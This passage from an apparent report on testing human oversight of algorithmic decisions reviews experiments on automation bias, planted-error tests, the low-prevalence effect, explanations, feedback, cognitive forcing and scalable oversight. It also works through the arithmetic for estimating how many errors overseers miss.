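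The payment scheme is reasonable, because real banks also want their money back. In later interviews, thirteen of the professionals generally put their employer's interests first. Participants said they would follow a biased instruction from their company even if they noticed that the AI favoured certain people. The experiment is therefore good evidence about organisations that give staff the final say and change nothing else, which is all that many of the policies in Green's collection require. It is weak evidence about people who are assigned to prevent discrimination and have the time and authority to do it. To test that arrangement, the researchers could have added a group whose pay depended partly on treating equally qualified men and women alike.

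The professionals were told which AI could discriminate, which should have made oversight easier, since overseers in real workplaces seldom get such a clear warning. They still followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and afterwards rated the two as equally fair. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a warning will make oversight work. But if even the strongest recommendations raised an applicant's chances by only about five percentage points, there was little room for the warning to reduce reliance on the generic AI. It might have mattered more to professionals who relied heavily on the AI.

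The ratings also show that testers cannot simply ask overseers how they use a system, because professionals who said they had relied on the AI were not measurably more likely to have followed its recommendations.

The tasks also limit what the experiment shows. HR professionals may be good at reading CVs or questioning candidates, but they have no special skill in using someone's age and income to guess how fast they can add. They had no information that the AI lacked, so they had little chance to correct it. In workshops after the experiment, they recognised that the tasks resembled their own work but objected to the choice of characteristics and the way the AI presented its advice. The researchers also excluded 985 of the 2,852 professionals who started, because they failed questions that checked whether they understood the task, but an employer would have to rely on such people too.

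An experiment can instead test practitioners on their own work. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested professional radiologists and varied whether they received an AI's predictions and whether they received contextual information that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two partly overlap. If a doctor and an AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is not two separate pieces of evidence. The study therefore found specific mistakes that a hospital could try to correct, on a task where the doctors had expertise to contribute.

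The main limitation of the hiring and lending experiment is its baseline. On its project page, the European Commission says the study asks whether biased advice makes human decisions more discriminatory and whether unbiased advice makes them less so. Those questions test the AI as a decision aid. A test of human oversight would ask whether the final choices were less discriminatory than the generic AI's own would have been. They probably were, because the AI strongly favoured men and the professionals followed only a little of its advice, so most of its bias never reached the applicants. On this measure the professionals may have been quite effective overseers, though largely because they ignored good and bad advice alike.

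The Commission's two public summaries of the experiment are both accurate but give different impressions. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", which suggests algorithm aversion. Its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says that overseers are "just as likely" to follow an AI whether or not it is designed to be fair, which a reader could easily mistake for automation bias. Both statements are true because the professionals followed the two systems equally rarely. A policymaker who read only the 2024 article might try to increase staff's trust in the AI, while one who read only the 2025 article might try to reduce it.

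The 2025 article also concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Neither article mentions that the professionals were paid for performance, not fairness, or that the jobs consisted of adding up numbers. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that professionals with the final say, a warning about bias and a reason to care about performance still made biased choices.

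### An experiment that changes only the label

In the hiring and lending experiment, the generic AI gave different recommendations from the fair one, graded more characteristics and came with a different warning. If the two groups of participants had behaved differently, it would have been hard to say why. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, avoided this problem by showing teachers the same wrong mark and changing only who had supposedly given it.

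Researchers recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece and showed each of them one piece of student work in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. They randomly varied whether the mark appeared to come from a colleague or an algorithmic grading system, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. A checklist showed the teachers which answers were right. The teachers then gave the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

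The suggested marks were three points too harsh or too lenient. When a harsh mark seemed to come from a colleague, the teachers' own marks were still 1.39 points out on average, compared with 1.59 when it seemed to come from an AI. The teachers therefore corrected a bit over half of a colleague's error and a bit under half of the AI's. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the teachers' marks were out by an average of 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

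The paper's headline figure is that the AI label widened the gap by 22% when the mark was harsh. This comes from a statistical model that estimates the label's effect at 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' county, subject, age, experience and other characteristics. The simple difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. The model's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50 points, or about 7% to 36% of the gap under a colleague's mark. There is good evidence that the label had an effect, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

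The interval for the lenient result runs from −0.63 to 0.41 points, so it does not exclude an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together and found that the effect of the label differed between harsh and lenient marks. This is better evidence of an asymmetry than the fact that only one of the two results was statistically significant.

The public registration helps show which comparisons the researchers had planned. In *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) registered a study of 600 teachers in two groups. A human graded first for one group and an AI for the other, and the researchers planned to measure how close the teachers' marks were to the first marks. The published study has more than twice as many teachers, separates harsh marks from lenient ones, and instead measures how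 far the teachers' marks were from the fair mark.

The change of outcome matters little, because for any mark between 5 and 8 in the harsh version, a point closer to the suggested mark is a point further from the fair one. Separating harsh from lenient marks matters more, because it gave the researchers two chances to find an effect, though they may have planned this in the parts of the registration that are not public. The result for harsh marks had a *p*-value of 0.003, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about three times in 1,000 if the label made no difference. Doubling it to allow for two tests gives 0.006, which is still strong evidence.

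Press coverage makes the finding sound more like a failure of detection. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article from the university of one of the researchers, says that the AI label reduced "the likelihood of correction". The experiment mainly measured how far the marks were from the fair one, not how many teachers made a correction. The teachers could also work out the right mark by counting the correct answers, but the article leaves out the checklist, so readers may think the error was hard to see. In signal detection terms, the label probably affected the teachers' threshold for overriding more than their sensitivity. The experiment cannot measure the two separately, because every suggested mark was wrong and the teachers had no right ones to override by mistake.

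The article highlights younger, more highly educated and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. In the paper, the effect was statistically significant in these groups and not in their counterparts, but some of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers advise caution about the differences.

It is also unclear why the label had this effect. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see a strict AI as competent. However, the teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after marking the work, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. On average, they also rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's, even when the mark was harsh. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more able.

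The label accounts for only a small part of the uncorrected error. Even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, teachers with the answers in front of them left nearly half of the error in place. Some may have disagreed about what the work deserved, though the findings held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point. Others may have been reluctant to stray far from any mark already on the page. The teachers also had little to gain from extra effort. The researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, however accurate the marking, and the median teacher finished in about seven minutes.

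A school that wants to know whether teachers can safely oversee an AI grader needs other comparisons. Every teacher in this experiment saw a suggested mark, so it cannot show whether they would have marked more fairly without one. The experiment also does not reproduce the errors of any particular grading system at the rate that system makes them. The team has since registered a trial that fills the first gap, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), in which some teachers mark with no AI input and others see an AI's suggested mark, with or without an explanation.

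## Planted errors and how many are needed

The wrong marks the Greek teachers saw were *planted errors*, which the researchers had inserted on purpose. A full planted-error test also includes correct outputs, so the tester can count false alarms as well as misses.

The alternative to planting errors is to wait for the algorithm to make them. If an algorithm errs once in 200 cases, an overseer who reviews 2,000 cases will encounter about ten errors. If the overseer catches seven, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 35% to 93%, so the overseer could be missing most errors or hardly any. The tester also has to find those ten errors, which means establishing the right answer in all 2,000 cases. A tester who counts only known errors will overestimate the catch rate, because the errors an overseer misses are less likely to become known. With planted errors, the tester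 already knows how many there are and what the right answers are.

### Designing the test

Planted errors are informative only if they resemble the errors that matter. A tester can estimate what share of real errors an overseer catches by planting copies of the algorithm's past mistakes in the proportions in which they occurred. If a benefits office plants only obvious errors, such as a claimant born in the future, a perfect score is weak evidence that staff would notice the algorithm counting someone's income twice. It helps to plant both kinds and report the scores separately.

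Planting errors at random tests whether an overseer catches single mistakes. To test whether the overseer also notices unfairness, the tester can concentrate the errors on one group, for example by rejecting 20 creditworthy applicants from the same region, and see if anyone reports the pattern. A loan officer might correct half of these rejections one by one without noticing what the applicants have in common.

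Overseers should not be able to tell which cases are planted. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that announced tests may inflate accuracy, because people can behave differently when they know they are being tested. Disguising planted cases takes work. The Houston Forensic Science Center gives mock cases to analysts who examine blood, drugs, guns and fingerprints. These analysts don't oversee an algorithm, but the problem of disguise is the same. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts recognised 51 of the 901 mock cases they completed between 2015 and 2018. Some cases were given away by forms with handwriting too neat for a police officer, and one by a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. The laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who spots a mock case and charges a dollar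 for a wrong guess. It uses the analysts' reasons to improve the disguise, although the reward also made them hyperaware of the programme.

A planted error must not affect anyone's real diagnosis, loan or police record. The simplest protection is to invent the person. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped old mammograms into a hospital's breast screening under fictitious names and blocked them from official interpretation. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report learned that the case was a test. In Houston, safeguards keep the mock DNA profiles out of the national database. If a tester instead changes the output on a real person's case, someone has to restore the correct output before the decision takes effect, even if the overseer missed the error.

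### The arithmetic

Suppose an overseer misses a share *p* of errors, and each planted error is an independent trial. The chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the overseer misses none, the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any miss rate that would make this result less than 5% likely. The highest miss rate that remains plausible is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 planted errors this comes to 9.5%, so an overseer who catches all 30 could still have a miss rate of nearly one in ten. As a rule of thumb, dividing three by the number of planted errors gives almost the same answer. The table also shows how much a single miss changes the result.

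| Planted errors | Highest plausible miss rate if none missed | Highest plausible miss rate if one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

To show that an overseer misses fewer than 1% of errors, a tester must plant 299 errors and the overseer must catch them all. Few overseers are likely to be that good, and a tester who only wants a rough estimate of the share an overseer catches can plant fewer. If an overseer catches 70 of 100 planted errors, the confidence interval runs from about 60% to 79%, which is far narrower than the interval for seven out of ten.

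Measuring false alarms, where an overseer reverses a right output, may take even more cases. An overseer who reverses none of 30 right outputs could still have a long-run false-alarm rate of 9.5%. If the algorithm errs once in 200 cases, then 1,000 cases contain five errors and 995 right outputs, and an overseer with that false-alarm rate would add about 95 errors. Even an overseer who catches every error must reverse fewer than about 0.5% of right outputs to reduce the total number of errors. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 598 right outputs with none reversed. A test with only 30 planted errors can't measure the false-alarm rate, which the verdict is most likely to depend on.

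A large total can mislead, as it does in the Houston programme. The laboratory judged all 901 completed cases satisfactory, which by the formula puts the failure rate below 0.33%. But 381 of those were blood tests and only 25 were mock firearms cases. For firearms alone, the highest plausible failure rate is about 11%. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a request to look for fingerprints on the packaging, and went ahead with an analysis that made this impossible. The case could still count as satisfactory because drug cases were judged on whether the analyst reported the expected substance.

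If 30 overseers see ten planted errors each, the 300 results measure the team's performance fairly precisely, but each person's score is as imprecise as the seven out of ten above.

### Physicians and a failing heart-sound system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, used planted errors to imitate a system that breaks down. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three sets of ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture on the screen came from different recordings, as an extra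 sign of malfunction.

Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others had to classify each recording first, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. This technique, called *cognitive forcing*, is meant to make people think for themselves before a machine's answer can influence them.

In the first stage, the physicians were right 81% of the time and the AI 90%. The physicians averaged about 1.9 mistakes in ten recordings to the AI's one, so they must have reversed at least about a tenth of its right answers. In the second and third stages, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians working without it. In the last stage, every AI output was wrong and the physicians were right 58% of the time, so they caught 58% of the errors. Random guessing would also have beaten the AI's score of zero in that stage.

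The physicians who answered first provide a better comparison. Their unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but in the last stage only 52% of their final answers were right. On balance, they had switched from right answers to the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system.

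Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65% in the last stage, 12.5 points higher than those who answered first, which is the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Based on the spread of scores within the two groups, the 95% confidence interval for this gap is roughly −2 to 27 points. Answering first is therefore unlikely to have helped much when the AI failed completely, but the study does not show that it did harm.

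Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly whether the system had changed. The physicians corrected over half of the failing system's errors, but a hospital that relied on them to report the failure would have heard from few of them. Catching single errors is a different task from noticing that a system has deteriorated, so a tester should score the two separately.

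The stages always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results, although the physicians' unaided answers stayed steady, which makes this less likely. The physicians saw no patients and had no other clinical information. Because the first stage contained only one error, the study shows little about how well physicians catch errors when the AI is working normally.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

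Airports have long planted errors in live work. *Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system reveals that it was fake. The results show how well the method works, but they don't measure how well people oversee algorithms, because the screener is searching the image rather than checking an algorithm's answer.

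*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. When 51 screeners judged 600 of the images, they found 34% unrealistic, for example because the threat was at an odd angle or a gun lay on top of a small purse. They found 65% unrealistic when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it put the threat in a bag.

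Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% figure probably overestimates how many real threats screeners would catch. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners, though from a different kind of test. Projected threats can still help rank screeners, since those who catch more of them also do better in a certification test.

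Supervisors use the results to decide who needs retraining. Under EU rules, many airports suspend screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate until they have had more training and passed a test. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a similar but secret monthly target for American screeners. Monthly scores can be imprecise. If a screener catches 44 of 50 projected threats, the confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 76% to 95%, so a good screener could be sent for retraining because of bad luck. The hit rate also ignores false alarms. GAO (2016) found that software problems had kept some airports' results out of the national authority's database, a problem the authority has since fixed.

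### Rare errors are easier to miss

Airports also project threats because screeners miss more of them when threats are rare. This effect of rarity is the main objection to planted-error tests. If an algorithm errs once in 200 cases and a tester plants 50 errors among 500, errors are about 20 times as common in the test as at work. Overseers may catch errors in the test that they would miss at work, which would make their scores too high.

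Evans and colleagues measured this *prevalence effect* among breast radiologists. Over nine months they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into ordinary screening at a hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), though the difference could be due to chance.

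Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in other ways, but they point out that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. Experiments that vary only the frequency of targets support their explanation. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a threat from 50% to 1% made misses four times as common. In the image-labelling experiments of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but it did not reduce misses in a condition where only 10% of images had a target and people already missed more than half of the targets.

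Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one (*g* = −1.80, 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not clearly change (*g* = 0.13, from −0.11 to 0.37). The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. Small studies found larger shifts than big ones, so the average probably overstates the shift. Some experiments find no effect on misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports one such experiment and suggests that its task may have been too easy.

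Most of this research concerns people searching pictures, not checking an algorithm's answers. The closest evidence on oversight is consistent with it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people monitoring an automated system caught more of its failures when it failed more often. Even then, they caught fewer than people doing the task by hand.

The objection affects good scores more than bad ones. If overseers miss many errors when errors are common, they will probably miss at least as large a share when errors are rare. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read ten mammograms with correct AI suggestions and then 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced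 readers rated 82% and 46% correctly. Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so rarity can't explain these failures, and readers might have missed a larger share of the errors if the system had erred less often.

Correcting a flattering test score by calculation can underestimate how many errors an overseer will miss. The calculation assumes that rarity changes only people's readiness to report an error. It combines the sensitivity measured with frequent planted errors and the false-alarm rate in ordinary work to estimate the miss rate there. For the breast radiologists, a laboratory sensitivity of 1.79 and the clinic's false-alarm rate of 20% imply that they would miss about 17% of the cancers, but they missed 30%. Chance may explain part of the difference, since there were only 50 cases of each kind, but a calculation that can be this inaccurate is a poor basis for trusting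 an overseer with people's health.

The tester can also plant errors at several rates, say 20%, 5% and 1%, and see how quickly detection falls as errors become rarer. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew roughly in line with the difference in frequency. But most of their low-frequency conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of cases, and few went below 1%, so the trend is weak evidence about an algorithm that errs once in 200 cases.

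The most direct solution is to plant errors about as rarely as they occur naturally, but this takes a long time. Planting one error in every 200 cases doubles the error rate in the example, to about 1%. At that pace, 30 planted errors take 6,000 cases and 299 take almost 60,000. An office that handles 400 cases a day would need 15 working days to plant 30 errors and 150 to plant 299. A small office may never be able to show a very low miss rate under realistic conditions.

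An organisation can instead make planted errors a permanent part of the work, as airports do, so that overseers always work under test conditions. This may also improve their performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, and pointing it out afterwards, helped the students find more of the rare Ts, with almost no false alarms. But when the students had to look for either a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the added displays contained it. An office that always plants the same kind of error may therefore train its overseers to find that kind, and its test scores will be a poor guide to how well they find other kinds.

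## Comparing ways of arranging oversight

An overseer who misses half of the planted errors has failed under one arrangement, with a particular screen, workload and set of instructions. The same person might do better if the screen explained the algorithm's outputs, or if they learned how their past cases had turned out. Testing only one arrangement cannot show whether nobody could do the task well or the organisation has set it up badly. An agency that gets a bad result should therefore compare several arrangements before giving up on oversight.

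A *factorial design* compares ways of arranging oversight efficiently by testing combinations of their features. With two features, each present or absent, researchers randomly assign participants to four groups. Every participant counts towards both comparisons, so the experiment needs about half as many people as two separate experiments of the same precision. It also shows whether the features interact, for example whether an explanation helps only people who also get feedback.

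### Explanations and feedback

Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, crossed these two features. A later version, with full results, is a chapter of Biermann (2024), *Of Discussions, Beliefs, and Algorithms*. Across four groups, 1,263 American online workers each saw 16 pictures containing between 942 and 3,084 dots. They had a minute to guess the number, then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess. The algorithm counted the dots in three patches and scaled up, but the patches came from the edges, where dots were sparser, so its estimates were far too low.

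The explanation showed people the patches and described the method but did not say that the estimate was too low. The feedback was the true number of dots, shown after each round. The table gives the average error in the revised guesses on a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 means being off by a factor of two.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Explanation | 1.26 | 0.79 |

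Feedback reduced the error by 0.42 without the explanation and by 0.47 with it. The explanation increased the error by 0.36 without feedback and by 0.31 with it. Each feature had about the same effect whether or not the other was present, so there is no sign of an interaction. The group with both did not differ significantly from the group with neither, so an organisation that introduced the two together could have concluded that neither made a difference, when feedback was helping and the explanation may have been doing harm.

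The explanation did make people more sceptical. Their revised guesses were about twice as far from the algorithm's estimate, on the same scale, as those of people with no help. But people can know that an estimate is too low without knowing the right number. Walter concludes that identifying bad advice and correcting it are separate skills. The explanation would have seemed successful in a test that only counted departures from the algorithm.

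It is unclear how much harm the explanation did. The 2022 paper reports that the explanation made decisions worse, while the 2024 version concludes only that it did not improve them. Some people who saw the explanation entered zero or other absurdly low numbers, perhaps because it confused or annoyed them. When the researchers excluded guesses below 100, the harm shrank and was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047).

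The benefit of feedback is clearer, but the reason for it is uncertain. The true number of dots in one picture is a good starting point for guessing the next, so people may have become better at the task without becoming better at judging the algorithm. With feedback alone, their first guesses were on average closer to the truth than the algorithm's estimate in 14 of the 16 rounds, whereas with no help the algorithm was closer in 14. Biermann suggests adding a group that gets feedback but no algorithm, which would separate the two effects. Still, this study is better evidence for feedback than the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, because the researchers assigned feedback at random.

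Feedback also has to be available. Walter considers feedback promising where the algorithm, task, data and overseer all stay the same. But a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and may have replaced the algorithm by then.

A fifth group of 302 people received both kinds of help, but the dots were evenly spread in every second picture they saw, which made the algorithm accurate. They followed it more closely in those rounds than in the others. People who can see why an algorithm fails may therefore learn when to use it, although this part of the experiment can't show whether the explanation or the feedback helped them.

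Explanations seem to help most when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. An explanation that points to the relevant clause in a contract may save that effort, but a list of the factors behind a credit score probably does not, because the loan officer still has to work out whether the score is right.

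### Answering before seeing the AI

Another remedy is to make overseers commit to an answer before they see the algorithm's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this as one of three cognitive forcing designs. In the other two, people had to click to see the AI's suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it. After exclusions, the analysis covered 199 lay people from Mechanical Turk, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals.

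When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With a forcing design, they were right 27% of the time and followed the AI's mistake 48% of the time instead of 64%. People without the AI got 49% of the same meals right, so forcing undid a good part of the damage from wrong suggestions, but far from all of it.

Forcing made almost no difference across all meals. People with a forcing design were right 57% of the time, against 56% for those without one. These figures imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing design did slightly worse, at about 67% against 72%. This small loss on three quarters of the meals mostly cancelled a large gain on the quarter where the AI was wrong. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%, far better than either group.

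The experiment is only indirect evidence about having people answer before they see the algorithm's answer, because its three designs did not differ significantly and the main results pool them. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to perform worse, which is a reason not to choose an arrangement by asking staff which one they prefer.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The physicians who classified heart sounds before seeing a failing AI's answer did no better than those who saw its answer first. Everyone in the dot experiment also answered first, yet those given no other help moved, on average, towards the algorithm's biased estimate in all 16 rounds. Answering first lets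 people compare their answer with the machine's, but it doesn't tell them which is right.

### Warnings, training and a second reviewer

A warning is the easiest remedy to add. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments on simulated medical decisions. In the first, they told participants either the AI's risk of error or its equivalent accuracy. Stressing the risk of error did more to protect people from the AI's bias. The wording of a warning is therefore worth testing, since "wrong in 10% of cases" may work better than "right in 90%". But warnings don't always work. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment knew which AI could discriminate, and still followed it as often as the fair one.

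A warning might also only make people more willing to override the algorithm, so a test should measure its effect on right outputs as well as wrong ones. Training aims to make people better at spotting errors, but Green's review found that automation bias often persisted after training. A fair test has to include kinds of error that the training did not cover, since people may improve only at what they practised, as the students who searched for rare letters did.

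None of these experiments included a second reviewer, but adding one could help or hurt, depending on whether overriding the tool takes one reviewer or both. The doctor in the earlier example corrects 40% of the tool's wrong outputs and reverses 5% of its right ones, leaving 105 errors in 1,000 cases, compared with 100 for the tool alone. Suppose a second doctor with the same rates reviews every case independently. If either doctor can override the tool, they correct 64 errors but add about 88, leaving 124, which is worse than with one doctor. If both must agree, they correct only 16 but add about two, leaving 86, which is better than the tool alone.

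The ranking reverses if missing an error is ten times as harmful as overriding a correct output. Total harm is then about 448 units if either doctor can override, 645 with one doctor, and 842 if both have to agree. The AI Act's requirement that two people separately confirm a biometric match is like letting either doctor override, since either person can block the match.

Two reviewers of the same case are unlikely to make mistakes independently, because they read the same file and see the same output. If each misses 60% of errors independently, both will miss 36% of them. A tester can plant errors, have two people judge the cases separately, and compare the share of errors that both miss with 36%. If the share is close to 60%, the second reviewer catches few of the errors the first one missed. A factorial version of this test would also vary whether the second reviewer sees the first one's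 decision.

### Doing better than deference

An oversight arrangement can appear to work because people are relying on a good algorithm rather than checking it. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 of 100 yes/no questions and guesses the rest, getting 65 right on average. An AI gets 70 right, including 49 of the 70 that the person doesn't know. If the person answers the 30 familiar questions and accepts the AI's answers to the rest, the combined score is 79. This is higher than either would score alone, even though the person hasn't checked any of the AI's answers.

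Suppose a better AI gets 90 right, including all 30 that the person knows. The same strategy then scores 90, no more than accepting everything would, and lets through all ten of the AI's errors. Because the AI improved, the oversight no longer appears to work.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that this strategy partly explains a well-known result from Bowman and colleagues (2022), who found that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia's team reanalysed the transcripts. On questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. We would expect this if people simply answered the questions they already knew, but it is not proof, since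 harder questions also lead to longer conversations. On questions about long stories that people had no time to read in full, where the strategy would have been of little use, conversation length made no clear difference.

The paper belongs to research on *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Its standard for a proposed method is that people who use the method must be right more often than if they had deferred to the AI on every answer. Many studies in the field use an AI that argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Always deferring then gives the right answer only 50% of the time, which is easy to beat, and people have no reason to trust the AI. Recchia and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people know that the AI is usually right.

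Two experiments used hard questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and half of them also saw arguments the model had written for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse than the model alone. Those who also saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly worse.

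In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers had more time and better pay. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received six research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer.

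GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants without the research questions were right 74% of the time and those with them 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each participant had done roughly 16 hours of research, but they did no better than if they had accepted every answer without reading it. The research questions seemed to do harm among the first 67 participants, but the other 39 showed no such effect.

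Online research raised participants' reported confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many said they had found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as support for it. That reasoning is sound only if a search would probably have turned up a contradiction had the answer been wrong, and here it often would not have. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth.

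The same experiment shows how a common measure of success, average confidence in the right answer, can mislead. On average, the research made people more confident in the right answers. But GPT-4 was right in three cases out of four, so anything that increased trust in all its answers would have had that effect. A tester who used only this measure could therefore mistake growing deference for successful checking.

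Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods, and that their results are little evidence about more elaborate ones, such as a debate between two AI systems over several rounds. The participants were also not experts in the relevant fields, and both models date from 2023. A lawyer checking an answer on contract law could well do better than someone who simply accepts the AI's answer. But the demand to show that oversight works applies to any arrangement.

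### Predicting arrangements that nobody has tested

Four features that can each be present or absent give 16 possible arrangements, and some features have many versions. For example, a system can show an AI's confidence as an exact probability, as one of three colours, or only in certain cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a way to predict the performance of many of these versions without testing each one.

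Suppose people have to judge whether statements are true, and an AI gives each statement a probability *x* of being true. The probabilities are *calibrated*, which means that of all the statements given 0.8, 80% really are true. The researchers measure two things once:

- how often people classify a statement correctly when they see the probability *x*, written *V*(*x*);
- how often the AI gives each probability, a distribution written *F*.

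The function *V* is what economists call a *sufficient statistic*: it contains everything about the people that the prediction needs. People may be lazy or overconfident, or may distrust machines, but the researchers don't have to know which, because *V* already reflects the result. If people decide every case and see the exact probability, their accuracy is the average of *V* over all the AI's probabilities:

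$$\text{accuracy} = \int_0^1 V(x)\,dF(x)$$

If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when *x* is above one half and "false" otherwise, so it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer can then give each case to whoever is more likely to get it right, for an accuracy of

$$W(x) = \max\{V(x),\; x,\; 1-x\}$$

In July 2024, the researchers had 1,501 Americans each check 30 statements based on Wikipedia to estimate *V*. Participants saw the probability OpenAI's GPT-4o gave that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each right answer. When the AI gave a probability of 0.5, participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. But when the AI was confident, they would have done better to follow it. Participants and the AI were about equally accurate at probabilities of 0.33 and 0.69, so the best arrangement was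 to let the AI decide cases outside that range and people decide those within it.

The same curve predicts how accurate people will be if they see less information. In one arrangement, the researchers sorted the statements into three groups (probably false, uncertain and probably true) and showed people only the average probability in each group (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81). At those three points on the curve, people are right 73%, 64% and 79% of the time. Weighting these figures by the share of statements in each group gives a predicted accuracy of 73.2%.

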